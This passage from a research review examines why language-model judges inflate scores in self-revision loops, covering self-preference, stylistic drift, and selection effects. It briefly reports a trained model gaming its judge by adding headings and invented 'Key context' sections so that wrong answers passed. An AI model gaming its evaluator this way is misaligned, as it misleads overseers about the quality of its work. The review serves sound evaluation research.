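Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with a related measure in *Beyond the Surface*. They asked each judge to choose between its own answers and another model's, then measured how much more often it chose its own than a panel of three other models did. The gap was 41.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. The panel is an imperfect standard, as it agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 comparisons.

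Other work suggests the opposite. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested five models on multiple-choice questions about long passages, where an answer is right or wrong. DeepSeek-V3, one of the stronger models, judged that it beat its rivals in 73% of comparisons, but it actually beat them in 66%. Weaker models underestimated themselves. The stronger models' accuracy as judges dropped the most when their own answer was wrong and their rival's was right.

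These results are compatible. A large model makes fewer mistakes when judging, which lowers its average bias, but it may more consistently treat the mistakes it does make as correct. The second tendency could matter more in a revision loop, because the loop is useful only when the draft has faults.

### Can models recognise their own writing?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that a model might overrate its own text because it recognises the text as its own. They use "recognise" to mean only that the model can, when asked, tell its own outputs from those of people or other models, and they do not claim that a model has any concept of itself.

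"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" (Panickssery et al., 2024) tests whether models that are better at recognising their own writing also prefer it more strongly. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people wrote summaries of news articles. In one test, a model saw two summaries and had to say which it had written. In another, it had to say which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and 500 training examples raised accuracy above 90%. Across the trained versions, preference for their own summaries increased roughly linearly with recognition accuracy.

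In another experiment, the researchers labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary falsely labelled as their own. The labels made no clear difference to these two models on the other collection, or to Llama 2 on either one.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that their findings don't establish that models prefer their own summaries because they recognize them, and that the study had no independent measure of the summaries' quality. Their results are also weaker when a judge scores one text at a time, as it usually does in revision. Without a second summary for comparison, all three models recognized their own summaries less accurately, and GPT-4 almost always answered that it hadn't written the summary, even when it had.

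When a model appears to recognize its own answer, it may instead be judging quality. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), Davidson, Surkov and colleagues had ten models write questions whose answers might reveal their author, like a bank's security questions. Each model then had to pick out its own answer from a set. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The models seemed to be picking the better answer and claiming it as theirs. Their choices followed much the same pattern when the researchers asked which answer they preferred.

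In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found little self-recognition in ten newer models. When asked to pick a text's author from a list of ten, the models were right about 10% of the time, the same as guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of them. The models' explanations often associated good writing with these two families.

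St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, explain much of the disagreement by differences in how researchers asked the question. Models recognized their own text better when they compared two texts than when they judged one. In comparisons, a model's tendency to claim a text as its own closely tracked its tendency to call that text better, which supports the quality explanation. But quality didn't explain everything, because when the researchers estimated accuracy for models with equal ratings from human users, 21 of 23 model configurations were still above chance.

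In the exception, a single text appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, and estimated accuracy at equal ratings stayed within five percentage points of chance. A revision loop creates roughly this situation when it leaves the draft in the conversation and asks the same model to score it.

Two interventions nonetheless support a causal link. Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in a judge's answer with synonyms. The judge then recognised the answer less often and became less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. The same edits had a smaller effect when the judge was comparing two other models' answers, so loss of quality is unlikely to be the main reason.

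St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, to recognise its own text. In a separate evaluation, it then ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average. After they trained it to claim text by a Qwen model as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. A second model showed the same pattern more weakly, but a third, Llama 3.1 8B, usually ranked its own answers lower after learning to recognise them.

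A further experiment by Mahbub and Feng suggests that recognition is only part of the explanation. They had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. This should have removed any clue to authorship, but self-preference increased. The judge now seemed to choose the answer it agreed with. A model that answers a question wrongly will often get it wrong again when judging, and hiding who wrote each answer cannot prevent that.

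### Favouritism or poor judgment

If a judge prefers its own wrong answer, it may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control to separate these explanations. They took questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, and measured the probability that the judge would vote for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the competitor's, and measured again. Only the difference between the two probabilities counts as favouritism.

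On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62.0%, and for other models' wrong answers with about 42.7%. That leaves 19.3 percentage points of favouritism, less than a third of the original 62.0%. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported.

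Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news-summary experiment. GPT-4 was harder on its own inferior summaries than on other models', by 18 points on one collection of articles and 23 on the other. This removes much of the support for the original finding, although the samples were small (59 and 104 summaries) and another model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were inferior. Self-preference remained under the control on some tasks, and on MMLU it was strongest in the larger models.

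Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored the selections, including their own, without knowing which model had made them. Seven gave their own selections higher scores on average. The effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. A list of story elements may offer too few clues for a model to recognise its own choices, so this result doesn't rule out self-preference in prose.

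Labeling a selection as "your own selection" instead of another model's raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. A revision prompt that refers to "your previous draft" could therefore inflate scores, as Chae and colleagues point out. This effect cannot explain the translation results, because Xu and colleagues' prompt didn't identify the author.

Whether models favour their own work is still an open question. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the effect slightly, whereas the label experiment would suggest an increase. Favouritism probably exists in some models on some tasks, but it seems much smaller than the raw gaps between self-scores and true quality.

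### Why the gap would grow

A judge that strongly prefers its own writing would not, for that reason alone, give higher scores from round to round. In the translation experiment, the model wrote the first version and every revision, so a fixed bonus for its own work would raise every score equally, adding to level bias but not to inflation.

In the essay experiment of Pan and colleagues, a person wrote the first version, so any bonus a model gives its own work should appear mainly at the first rewrite, when the model becomes the author. The bonus should also raise the offline judge's scores, because that judge was the same model that rewrote the essays. But GPT-3.5's offline scores for its own rewrites stayed close to the annotators' scores.

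Blind spots are a more promising explanation, although they don't always make the bias grow either. Suppose a translation has three major errors and the judge detects two of them. The judge's score is −10, the true score is −15, and the bias is 5. If the writer corrects the two detected errors, the scores become 0 and −5, and the bias is still 5. If the writer instead rewords them so that the judge no longer detects them, the scores become 0 and −15, and the bias grows to 15.

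An all-or-nothing score, by contrast, can make bias appear even as a sentence improves. Suppose a sentence lacks ten required words and the judge detects only eight of the omissions. Both the judge and the checking program give it 0. Once the writer adds those eight words, the judge gives it 1, but the program still gives it 0 because two words are missing. This probably explains part of the rise in the sentence-writing task.

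The translation results need the less innocent explanation, since the models stopped listing errors that the annotator could still see. Either something about the new wording made the errors harder for the judge to detect, or the loop was just keeping revisions whose errors the judge had missed by chance. Xu and colleagues found that the translations became more fluent over the rounds without becoming more accurate, which could have made the errors harder to detect.

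## The view that revision moves text toward a style that models favour

Language models may favour the same style of prose, and each rewrite may bring a text closer to that style. If so, the judge's scores could rise even if it doesn't favour its own work. The translations that became more fluent but no more accurate fit this account.

This view holds only if rewriting pushes texts in a consistent direction and model judges reward that direction more than people do. There is strong evidence that rewriting has a consistent direction, but the evidence that judges reward it is more mixed. Very few experiments have tested whether the judge's feedback plays any part.

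### Smoother translations

Xu and colleagues tracked the style of the Yoruba translations with UniEval, a trained program that scores several qualities of a text separately. The fluency and understandability scores of translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini rose over the rounds of revision.

A fluent translation can have very little to do with the original. In one example, a sentence about mice that used to have diabetes became one about "four sugar-free sodas that are very low in calories". A judge that relied on fluency would barely penalise that translation, especially if it handled Yoruba poorly. UniEval is also a trained model, so its scores may partly reflect the same stylistic preferences as the judges' scores.

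A second test used 100 Yoruba sentences translated by Madlad400-10b, a multilingual translation model. GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini each paraphrased the translations, with a prompt to rewrite them in their own style, not to improve them. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated Madlad's versions, but the bias of all three models rose after the paraphrasing. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to a drop in quality that the models scored as an improvement.

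This is what one would expect if models give a certain style higher scores. However, each model scored only its own paraphrases, so the test can't distinguish a preference that models share from a preference for their own output. GPT-4 would also have had to score Gemini's paraphrases to tell the two apart. Paraphrasing may also make a translation's errors harder to find without the reference, whatever the style.

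### Predictable text

One candidate for the shared taste is a liking for predictable text. A language model can measure how predictable a text is by working out the probability it would have given to each token in turn. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁, p₂ and so on are their probabilities. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50, the same as for a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Familiar wording has low perplexity. A model's own output usually does too, because the model generates text by drawing tokens to which it gives high probability.

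Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether model judges favour text they find predictable. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question. For each of six open models, they grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the model finds a text, and compared how often the model and the human voters preferred each answer. Four models favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, and the pattern was about the same whether or not the model had written one of the answers. The other two, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, did not fit the pattern. Several Llama models added later were also more sensitive to perplexity than people were.

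If this is right, much of what looks like self-preference is a preference for familiar text, and a model's own text is the most familiar to it. But Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so the explanation remains untested on the model with the strongest self-preference of the eight they measured. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time.

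The finding is also a correlation, and predictable answers may differ from surprising ones in length or subject. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that high perplexity may indicate subjects the judge handles poorly. The subject stays the same in a revision loop, so that part of the effect would not raise the score. In Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing experiment, putting a rival's answer into the judge's own style did not make the judge favour it more, which also counts against this view.

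### What a rewrite changes

*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) measured the direction of change by having GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. The stories averaged 244 words and came from sources such as Reddit posts and transcripts of spoken memories. Each model rewrote every story once under each of three prompts: improve the story, rewrite it, or improve it while preserving the author's voice.

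Van Nuenen measured 13 features that scholars use to describe style. The table gives the results for the "improve" prompt, averaged over the three models. The effect size is Cohen's d, the average change divided by a standard deviation. By convention, a value of 0.8 or more is large.

| Feature | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text taken up by its 50 commonest words | −11.5% | −1.76 |
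| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | −8.4% | −1.13 |
| Richness of vocabulary (Honoré's R) | +32.7% | +1.74 |
| Diversity of vocabulary (MTLD) | +52.7% | +1.59 |
| Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| Variety of three-character sequences | +3.2% | +1.37 |
| Repetition of words (Yule's K) | −19.9% | −0.91 |
| Commas | +66.6% | +1.40 |
| Dashes | +325.7% | +1.12 |
| Sentence length | +7.1% | +0.33 |
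| Emotion words | +14.4% | +0.58 |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | −31.4% | −0.48 |

All three models moved each of the 13 features in the same direction, although GPT-5.4's changes were on average less than half the size of Gemini's. In one story, "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying". The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

The rewrites also changed how the narrators explained themselves. Phrases such as "looking back" and abstract nouns such as "realization" became more common, and words such as "because" became rarer. The choral-speaking essay gained similar reflections at its end, so revision may produce them even without feedback that calls for them.

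The average effect size was 1.11 with the "improve" prompt and 1.16 with the plain "rewrite" prompt, so the word "improve" was not responsible for the shift in style. Asking the model to preserve the author's voice lowered the effect size to 0.76, which is still close to large. That request sometimes backfired, as when Claude rewrote a plainly told story about messaging a stranger online to include lines such as "Even strangers. Maybe especially strangers."

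The rewrites were also more predictable. Van Nuenen measured their perplexity with GPT-2, an older model that had written none of them, and found that it fell for all three rewriting models. This supports the perplexity explanation. But GPT-5.4, which changed the 13 features least, lowered perplexity most (an effect size of 1.18, against 0.44 for Claude and 0.19 for Gemini). A judge could therefore reward polished style without rewarding predictability, or the reverse.

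Revising texts in a consistent direction also makes them more alike. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three models edit 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific papers from before the release of ChatGPT, using ordinary prompts such as requests to rephrase or to correct the grammar. The edits preserved the meaning well, but the researchers report that the variance in the texts' complexity fell by 21% to 50%.

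Their detailed figures for the rephrasing and grammar prompts are a little less uniform. Variance fell by about 16% to 51% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, prompt and source, though one of those falls was not statistically significant. In the other combination, Llama 3 with the grammar prompt raised the variance of the scientific papers by about 23%, but this rise was not significant either.

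Sourati and colleagues also found that the rewrites contained fewer clues to who wrote them. A program that guessed authors' age groups scored 0.351 on the originals and 0.260 on the rewrites, compared with 0.244 for random guessing. Polishing may therefore remove the sense of a person behind the words, which could help explain why the judge favoured the later drafts in the essay experiment but the annotators didn't.

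### Fifteen paraphrases in a row

Most of these studies rewrote each text once, but a revision loop rewrites it repeatedly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a sentence for 15 rounds, each time starting from the previous paraphrase. The wording soon began to alternate between two forms rather than drifting further and further from the original. In one example, a Senate rule was "a safeguard" against "dominating the minority" in rounds 7 and 9, and "a protection" against "overpowering the minority" in round 8.

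The researchers measured this with a score for how closely each version resembles the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Here Tᵢ is the version after i rounds, and d is the share of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other. A τ of 1 means every version exactly repeats the one two rounds before. For English sentences, τ ranged from 0.60 for Llama3-70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. In a test on whole paragraphs, τ was 0.80 for paraphrasing and 0.86 for polishing, which is closer than paraphrasing to what a revision loop does.

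The cycles persisted when the researchers switched between four models or varied the prompt from round to round. The models seemed to share an attractor, which in dynamical systems theory is a state or cycle that a process keeps settling into. Each new version was also easier to predict than the last, even when the researchers used Llama3-8B to measure the perplexity of other models' paraphrases.

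That last result is weaker evidence for a shared stylistic preference than it seems. Wang and colleagues measured the perplexity of each version given the previous one, so a low value shows that a paraphrase is easy to predict from the version before it, not that the text is predictable on its own. Their procedure also favoured predictable text because they kept the most probable of ten generated candidates at each step.

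Revision with feedback should be less prone to cycles than paraphrasing. A paraphrase has to keep the meaning, so the next paraphrase can always undo it, but a writer responding to criticism may add or remove sentences. Still, the experiment suggests that purely stylistic change soon reaches a limit.

### Wording that raises the score

The studies so far show how rewriting changes a text's style, but none had a judge score the result. To find out which styles judges score higher, researchers have changed a text's style while keeping its content the same.

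Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, did this with 504 machine-learning papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference. Claude Opus 5 produced two versions of each paper, a confident one with more boosters (words such as "clearly" and "demonstrates") and a hedged one with more hedges (such as "may" and "suggests"). Six models then reviewed the versions one at a time and rated each from 1 to 10.

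| Reviewer | Original | Confident version | Hedged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six reviewers gave the confident versions higher average scores than the hedged ones, and the difference could change whether a paper passed the acceptance threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put 21.0% of the papers above the threshold only in the confident version, and 2.8% only in the hedged version. Every reviewer also gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness and evidence, although the evidence was the same.

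The comparison with the original papers supports the style account much less. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, by about a tenth of a point. Claude and Gemini scored the originals significantly higher, and the other two reviewers' scores did not differ significantly.

This is partly because the hedged versions were much further from ordinary scientific prose. The originals contained 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6. Further tests with three of the reviewers confirmed that hedging mattered most. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three, while removing the extra boosters lowered only Claude's. Adding boosters to the hedged versions lowered their scores further. Judges seem to penalise heavy hedging more than they reward confidence, so a revision loop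 would gain little from making a draft more confident unless it hedged a lot to begin with.

Gemini's scores fit this account least well. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also produced versions that imitated native and non-native English, and Gemini gave both an average of 4.7. All four kinds of rewrite therefore scored at least half a point below the originals. If models simply preferred prose that models had polished, at least one kind should have scored higher than the originals. Some authors may already have used a model to polish their papers, which would leave less to gain from another rewrite. The rewriting prompts also removed references to appendices, which might have lowered the scores. Even if both explanations are right, the result doesn't support the idea that models share a taste in prose.

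Formatting had a larger effect in *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026). GPT-4o, given the correct answers, judged whether short answers to factual questions were right. Su then had GPT-4o add headings, bullet points and structure to the same answers without changing their content, and judge them again. On one test, GPT-4o accepted 8 of 150 answers (5.3%) from a small model, Qwen3-4B, before the reformatting and 26 (17.3%) after it. Across the models that had not learned to exploit the judge, the gain was between 7.3 and 12.7 percentage points. When a newer OpenAI model did the reformatting, the gain reached 17.3 points.

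These are large effects for a task with a right answer, where style should hardly matter. But the reformatting model might have corrected some answers despite its instructions, and Su didn't report how many reformatted answers contained the right one. The sets of 150 questions were also small, although the judge was consistent when Su repeated one model's grading five times.

### Drift and convergence

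The narratives, the Reddit stories and the paraphrased sentences all changed consistently without any judge, so a revision loop would probably make texts more alike even if the writer ignored all the feedback. For instance, growing similarity among papers rewritten for AI reviewers does not by itself show that the reviewers' preferences caused it.

The change in style can be split into two parts. Let S₀ be some measure of a text's style before revision, Sₜ(0) the same measure after t rewrites without feedback, and Sₜ(J) the measure after t rewrites with feedback from judge J. Then

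Sₜ(J) − S₀ = [Sₜ(0) − S₀] + [Sₜ(J) − Sₜ(0)]

The first bracket is drift, the change that rewriting produces by itself. The second is the effect of the feedback. That effect counts as convergence on the judge only if it moves the text toward what judge J rewards. If it does, feedback from a judge with different preferences should move the text in a different direction.

Drift and convergence can both inflate scores, but they call for different remedies. Convergence is a case of Goodhart's law, and a designer could reduce it by changing the judge or hiding its preferences from the writer. Drift happens even when the writer is not optimising for the score. If the judge gives higher scores to the style that models drift toward, hiding the feedback will not stop scores from rising.

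Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) provide the best evidence that drift alone can lead a judge to favour a revision, in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. In one example, a command meant to delete a website's inactive accounts deleted all of them instead. A model revised each faulty answer twice, once with simulated user feedback explaining how to fix the error and once without feedback.

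With Gemini 3 Flash as the writer, the feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6%. But when a stronger Gemini model judged the two revisions, it preferred the one written without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one written with feedback in 27.2%, and called the rest ties. Some of those choices may have been reasonable, since both revisions often fixed the error. However, in the 205 cases where only the revision with feedback fixed it, the judge chose that revision just 54.6% of the time.

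A classification of the edits suggests why. Revisions with feedback contained more changes to facts, logic and completeness, and fewer to tone, concision and formatting, than revisions without it. When a model has no particular fault to fix, it seems to polish the style instead, and the judge often gives the polished text a higher score.

The result has exceptions. When a weaker model, Qwen3-8B, revised text with planted errors, the judge preferred the revisions made with feedback, probably because the remaining errors were easier for the judge to detect. On complaints from real users, the judge preferred both models' revisions made without feedback, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a less reliable measure of whether those revisions had solved the problem. The feedback never came from the judge, so the experiment can't show that revisions converge on the judge's preferences.

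In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate sentences from parliamentary records. All seven models then scored and commented on each translation, including their own, and the translator used this feedback to revise its work. The researchers measured quality with xCOMET, a program that estimates translation quality, and multiplied its scores by 100.

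| Version | Average quality |
|---|---|
| Original translation | 83.46 |
| Revised with feedback, average over all seven judges | 82.13 |
| Revised with the model's own feedback | 81.40 |

A second attempt without feedback gave a slight improvement of 0.39 points, although on a smaller sample. Feedback therefore had a mostly harmful effect that rewriting alone did not. More detailed feedback was worse. When the researchers reworded the same criticism at two levels of detail, average quality was 83.30 with the short version and 80.67 with the long one.

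This shows that the second bracket in the formula is probably not zero, at least for quality. Liu and colleagues reported neither the style of the revisions nor whether the judges preferred them, so the feedback may have moved the text toward a style the judges favour, or the writers may just have damaged good translations while trying to act on too many comments.

The other way to test for convergence is to change the judge. Xu and colleagues replaced the models' own feedback with feedback from InstructScore, a program that compares a translation with the reference and marks its errors. All three models' translations then improved according to BLEURT. GPT-4's final version of the sentence about the mice was "We now have 4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic that were diabetic". This is clumsier than the version GPT-4 reached with its own feedback, but almost entirely accurate. In this example,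 the style of the text seems to have depended on the judge. However, Xu and colleagues reported fluency only for the loop with self-feedback, so their results don't show whether the pattern holds generally. InstructScore was also better informed than the models when they judged their own work, because it had the reference translation.

The clearest case of a model adopting the style its judge favours comes from training. Su had found the formatting effect while investigating a version of Qwen3-4B trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. By the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the trained model's answers on a test not used in training, but only 6.7% contained the right answer. The model had started adding headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. Headings appeared in 59% of its answers on another test, compared with at most 22% in any other training run. Reformatting its answers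 lowered their scores in three of four tests, as one would expect if the model had already learned the format the judge scored highest.

Even this evidence has gaps. Su trained 12 models with at least some reward from GPT-4o's verdicts, and only one developed the habit. Su later switched to a judge with a much shorter prompt and never saw the problem again, but the problem was so rare under the old judge that the switch may not be the reason. Training also changes a model's weights over hundreds of steps, while a revision loop usually has ten rounds or fewer.

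| Study | Compares feedback with none | Changes the judge giving feedback | Measures style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nuenen; Wang and colleagues; Sourati and colleagues | No, never uses feedback | No | Yes |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Yes, but the feedback imitates or comes from users | No | Yes, by type of edit |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, seven judges | No |
| Xu and colleagues | No | Yes, self-feedback or InstructScore | Only with self-feedback |
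| Su | In training only | In training only | Only with the old judge |

None of these experiments combines all three features in a revision loop. Drift is well established, and at least some judges reward it. Convergence on a judge is plausible, but there is little evidence for it in loops without training.

Scores kept rising in the translation experiment even though a model had also written the first version. This is hard to explain by drift, because most of the stylistic change should come when a model first rewrites a person's text. The timing of inflation is just as hard to explain by a fixed bonus for a model's own work.

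## The view that the rise is partly earned and partly statistical

A sceptic can accept the earlier account of how rewriting changes a text and still doubt that models are biased towards their own work. Revision improves some texts, and a good model is often right to prefer its own answer. Judges also make mistakes on hard material regardless of who wrote it, and a loop that keeps only higher-scoring versions will keep some that scored higher by chance.

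### What Self-Refine measured

Revision loops became popular because the early results were good. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, tested GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with up to four rounds of revision. One model wrote, criticised and rewrote each output, with all its earlier drafts and feedback in the prompt. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Task | Measure | First output | After revision |
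|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence containing up to 30 given words | Program checks for the words | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | Share of programs optimised | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Mathematics problems | Share solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| Making code readable | GPT-4 estimates the share of well-named variables | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Replying in a conversation | Preference votes | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Preference votes | 3.8 | 36.2 |
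| Inventing an acronym | Preference votes | 30.4 | 56.0 |

The first two rows are the best evidence of real improvement, because no model does the scoring. Averaged over the three models, the score for including the given words rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round and 49.7 after three.

The preference votes are weaker evidence. The two figures for conversation are shares of one vote and add up to 100, so they don't show that quality tripled. Madaan and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a stand-in for human voters, and put its agreement with human preferences at 68% to 82%. The human voters were the researchers themselves, who didn't know which output was which. On 150 conversations, they preferred the revised reply 47.6% of the time and the first reply 19.7% of the time, and had no preference in the rest.

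The models hardly improved at mathematics because they rarely found their own mistakes. One version of GPT-3.5 responded to 94% of its solutions with "everything looks good". The other version gained nothing from its own feedback, but the share of problems it solved rose by 4.8 percentage points when the researchers told it which answers were wrong.

Two further tests suggest that the feedback mattered. When the task was to reverse the sentiment of reviews, the model scored 43.2 with its own specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. People also preferred the revised outputs to all four unrevised attempts by the same model, so the gain didn't come just from having more tries.

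These results show that H, the independent measure of quality, can rise. They don't rule out inflation, because the judge's score could have risen more.

A more recent result shows that some of the rise doesn't depend on a model grading its own work. In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026), judges from other model families, outside the revision loop, rated 72 research ideas without knowing how a model had produced them. Refined ideas averaged 6.87 on a scale from 1 to 9, and unrefined ones 5.31. But every judge was a language model, so a style that models in general score highly could also explain the difference.

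### When a model is right to prefer its own answer

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates legitimate from harmful self-preference. It uses mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs, all of which have checkable answers. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, because order can affect the verdict.

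Two of the measures use only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right:

legitimate ratio = (times the judge chose its own answer and was right) / (times it chose its own answer)

harmful propensity = (times the judge chose its own wrong answer) / (times its own answer was wrong)

Qwen2.5-72B, one of the largest judges, had a legitimate ratio of 96.6% in mathematics. When it was wrong and the other model was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time (its harmful propensity). In mathematics and on the multiple-choice questions, this tendency was stronger in models that made fewer mistakes, but the pattern was weaker for programs.

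A model's legitimate ratio and harmful propensity can both be high because they have different denominators. Suppose a model and its rival disagree on 100 problems, and the model is right about 90 of them. It chooses its own answer in 88 of those 90 cases and in 8 of the 10 cases where it is wrong, for a total of 96. Its legitimate ratio is 88 out of 96, or 92%, and its harmful propensity is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

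The legitimate ratio may overstate how well judges tell right answers from wrong ones. In the same example, a model that always chose its own answer without reading either one would have a ratio of 90%. Chen and colleagues also found that models that solved more problems were more accurate judges, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.90. This finding has the same weakness, because one of the two answers was always the judge's own, so a strong model could get most verdicts right just by choosing its own answer every time.

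Judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned before giving a verdict. The bias was highest when the judge answered immediately, lower when it first reasoned step by step, and lowest in models trained to reason at length. Those last judges were different models built on the same base models, so their training may explain part of the improvement. Roytburg and colleagues later tested step-by-step reasoning with their own control and got inconsistent results. The Qwen models seemed to favour themselves more after reasoning.

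### Ordinary error on hard questions

Roytburg and colleagues devised a control, which they call an evaluator-quality baseline, to measure how much of the apparent self-preference is ordinary error. For each question where the judge's answer was worse than a competitor's, let Δ be the probability that the judge votes for its own answer minus the probability that it votes for another model's inferior answer. If Δ averages zero, the judge favors its own inferior answers no more than it favors other models' inferior answers. A statistical test then checks whether the average exceeds zero by more than chance would explain.

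| Judge | Task | Questions | Average probability of a vote for its own worse answer | Average Δ, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 20 | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 29 | 49.7% | 9.4 (not significant) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Multiple choice | 58 | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Multiple choice | 210 | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General requests | 2,261 | 37.6% | 4.9 |

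Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to experiments from four earlier studies. About 51% of the results, or roughly 28 of 54 combinations of judge and dataset, remained statistically significant.

This gives the self-bias account considerable support. If no judge favoured itself, about three of 54 tests would be significant by chance, far fewer than the 28 that were. However, the 51% doesn't measure how large the self-preference was. With 2,261 questions, even an excess of 4.9 points was significant, and across all the experiments only about a tenth of the original self-preference remained after the control.

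The other half of the results does not show that those judges were impartial either. Qwen2.5-7B's excess of 9.4 points in mathematics was based on only 29 questions and just missed statistical significance. The test has the fewest questions for strong models, because they make few mistakes, but Chen and colleagues found that these models were the most inclined to defend their mistakes.

The baseline weakens the claim that score inflation comes from a preference for the model's own work, but not the claim that revision exploits the judge's errors. A judge that would accept a wrong answer from anyone will also accept it from the writer, and a revision loop can exploit that error just as well as it can exploit favouritism.

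### What selection does by itself

An accept-if-better rule can raise the recorded score even when the text never improves. Suppose every version of a text has the same true quality, q. Each score is q plus a random error, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The recorded score after t revisions is then the highest of t + 1 scores.

With one revision there are two scores, a and b. The higher one can be written as

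max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

The first part averages q, the same as the original score, so the expected rise is the average of the second part. The difference a − b has a standard deviation of s√2, and the average size of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. This gives

expected rise = ½ × √(2/π) × s√2 = s/√π ≈ 0.56s

With more revisions, the expected rise is s times the expected maximum of n = t + 1 draws from a standard normal distribution:

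e(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x.

| Revisions | Expected rise in the recorded score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56s |
| 2 | 0.85s |
| 3 | 1.03s |
| 5 | 1.27s |
| 10 | 1.59s |

The whole rise is inflation, because quality hasn't changed. More than a third of the ten-round rise comes from the first revision, and the curve then flattens. Chance produces this shape, though it may look as if the text is approaching its best possible form.

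In practice the versions will differ in quality, and the rule will then keep some real improvements. If quality also varies independently and normally from version to version, with standard deviation v, the real share of the rise is

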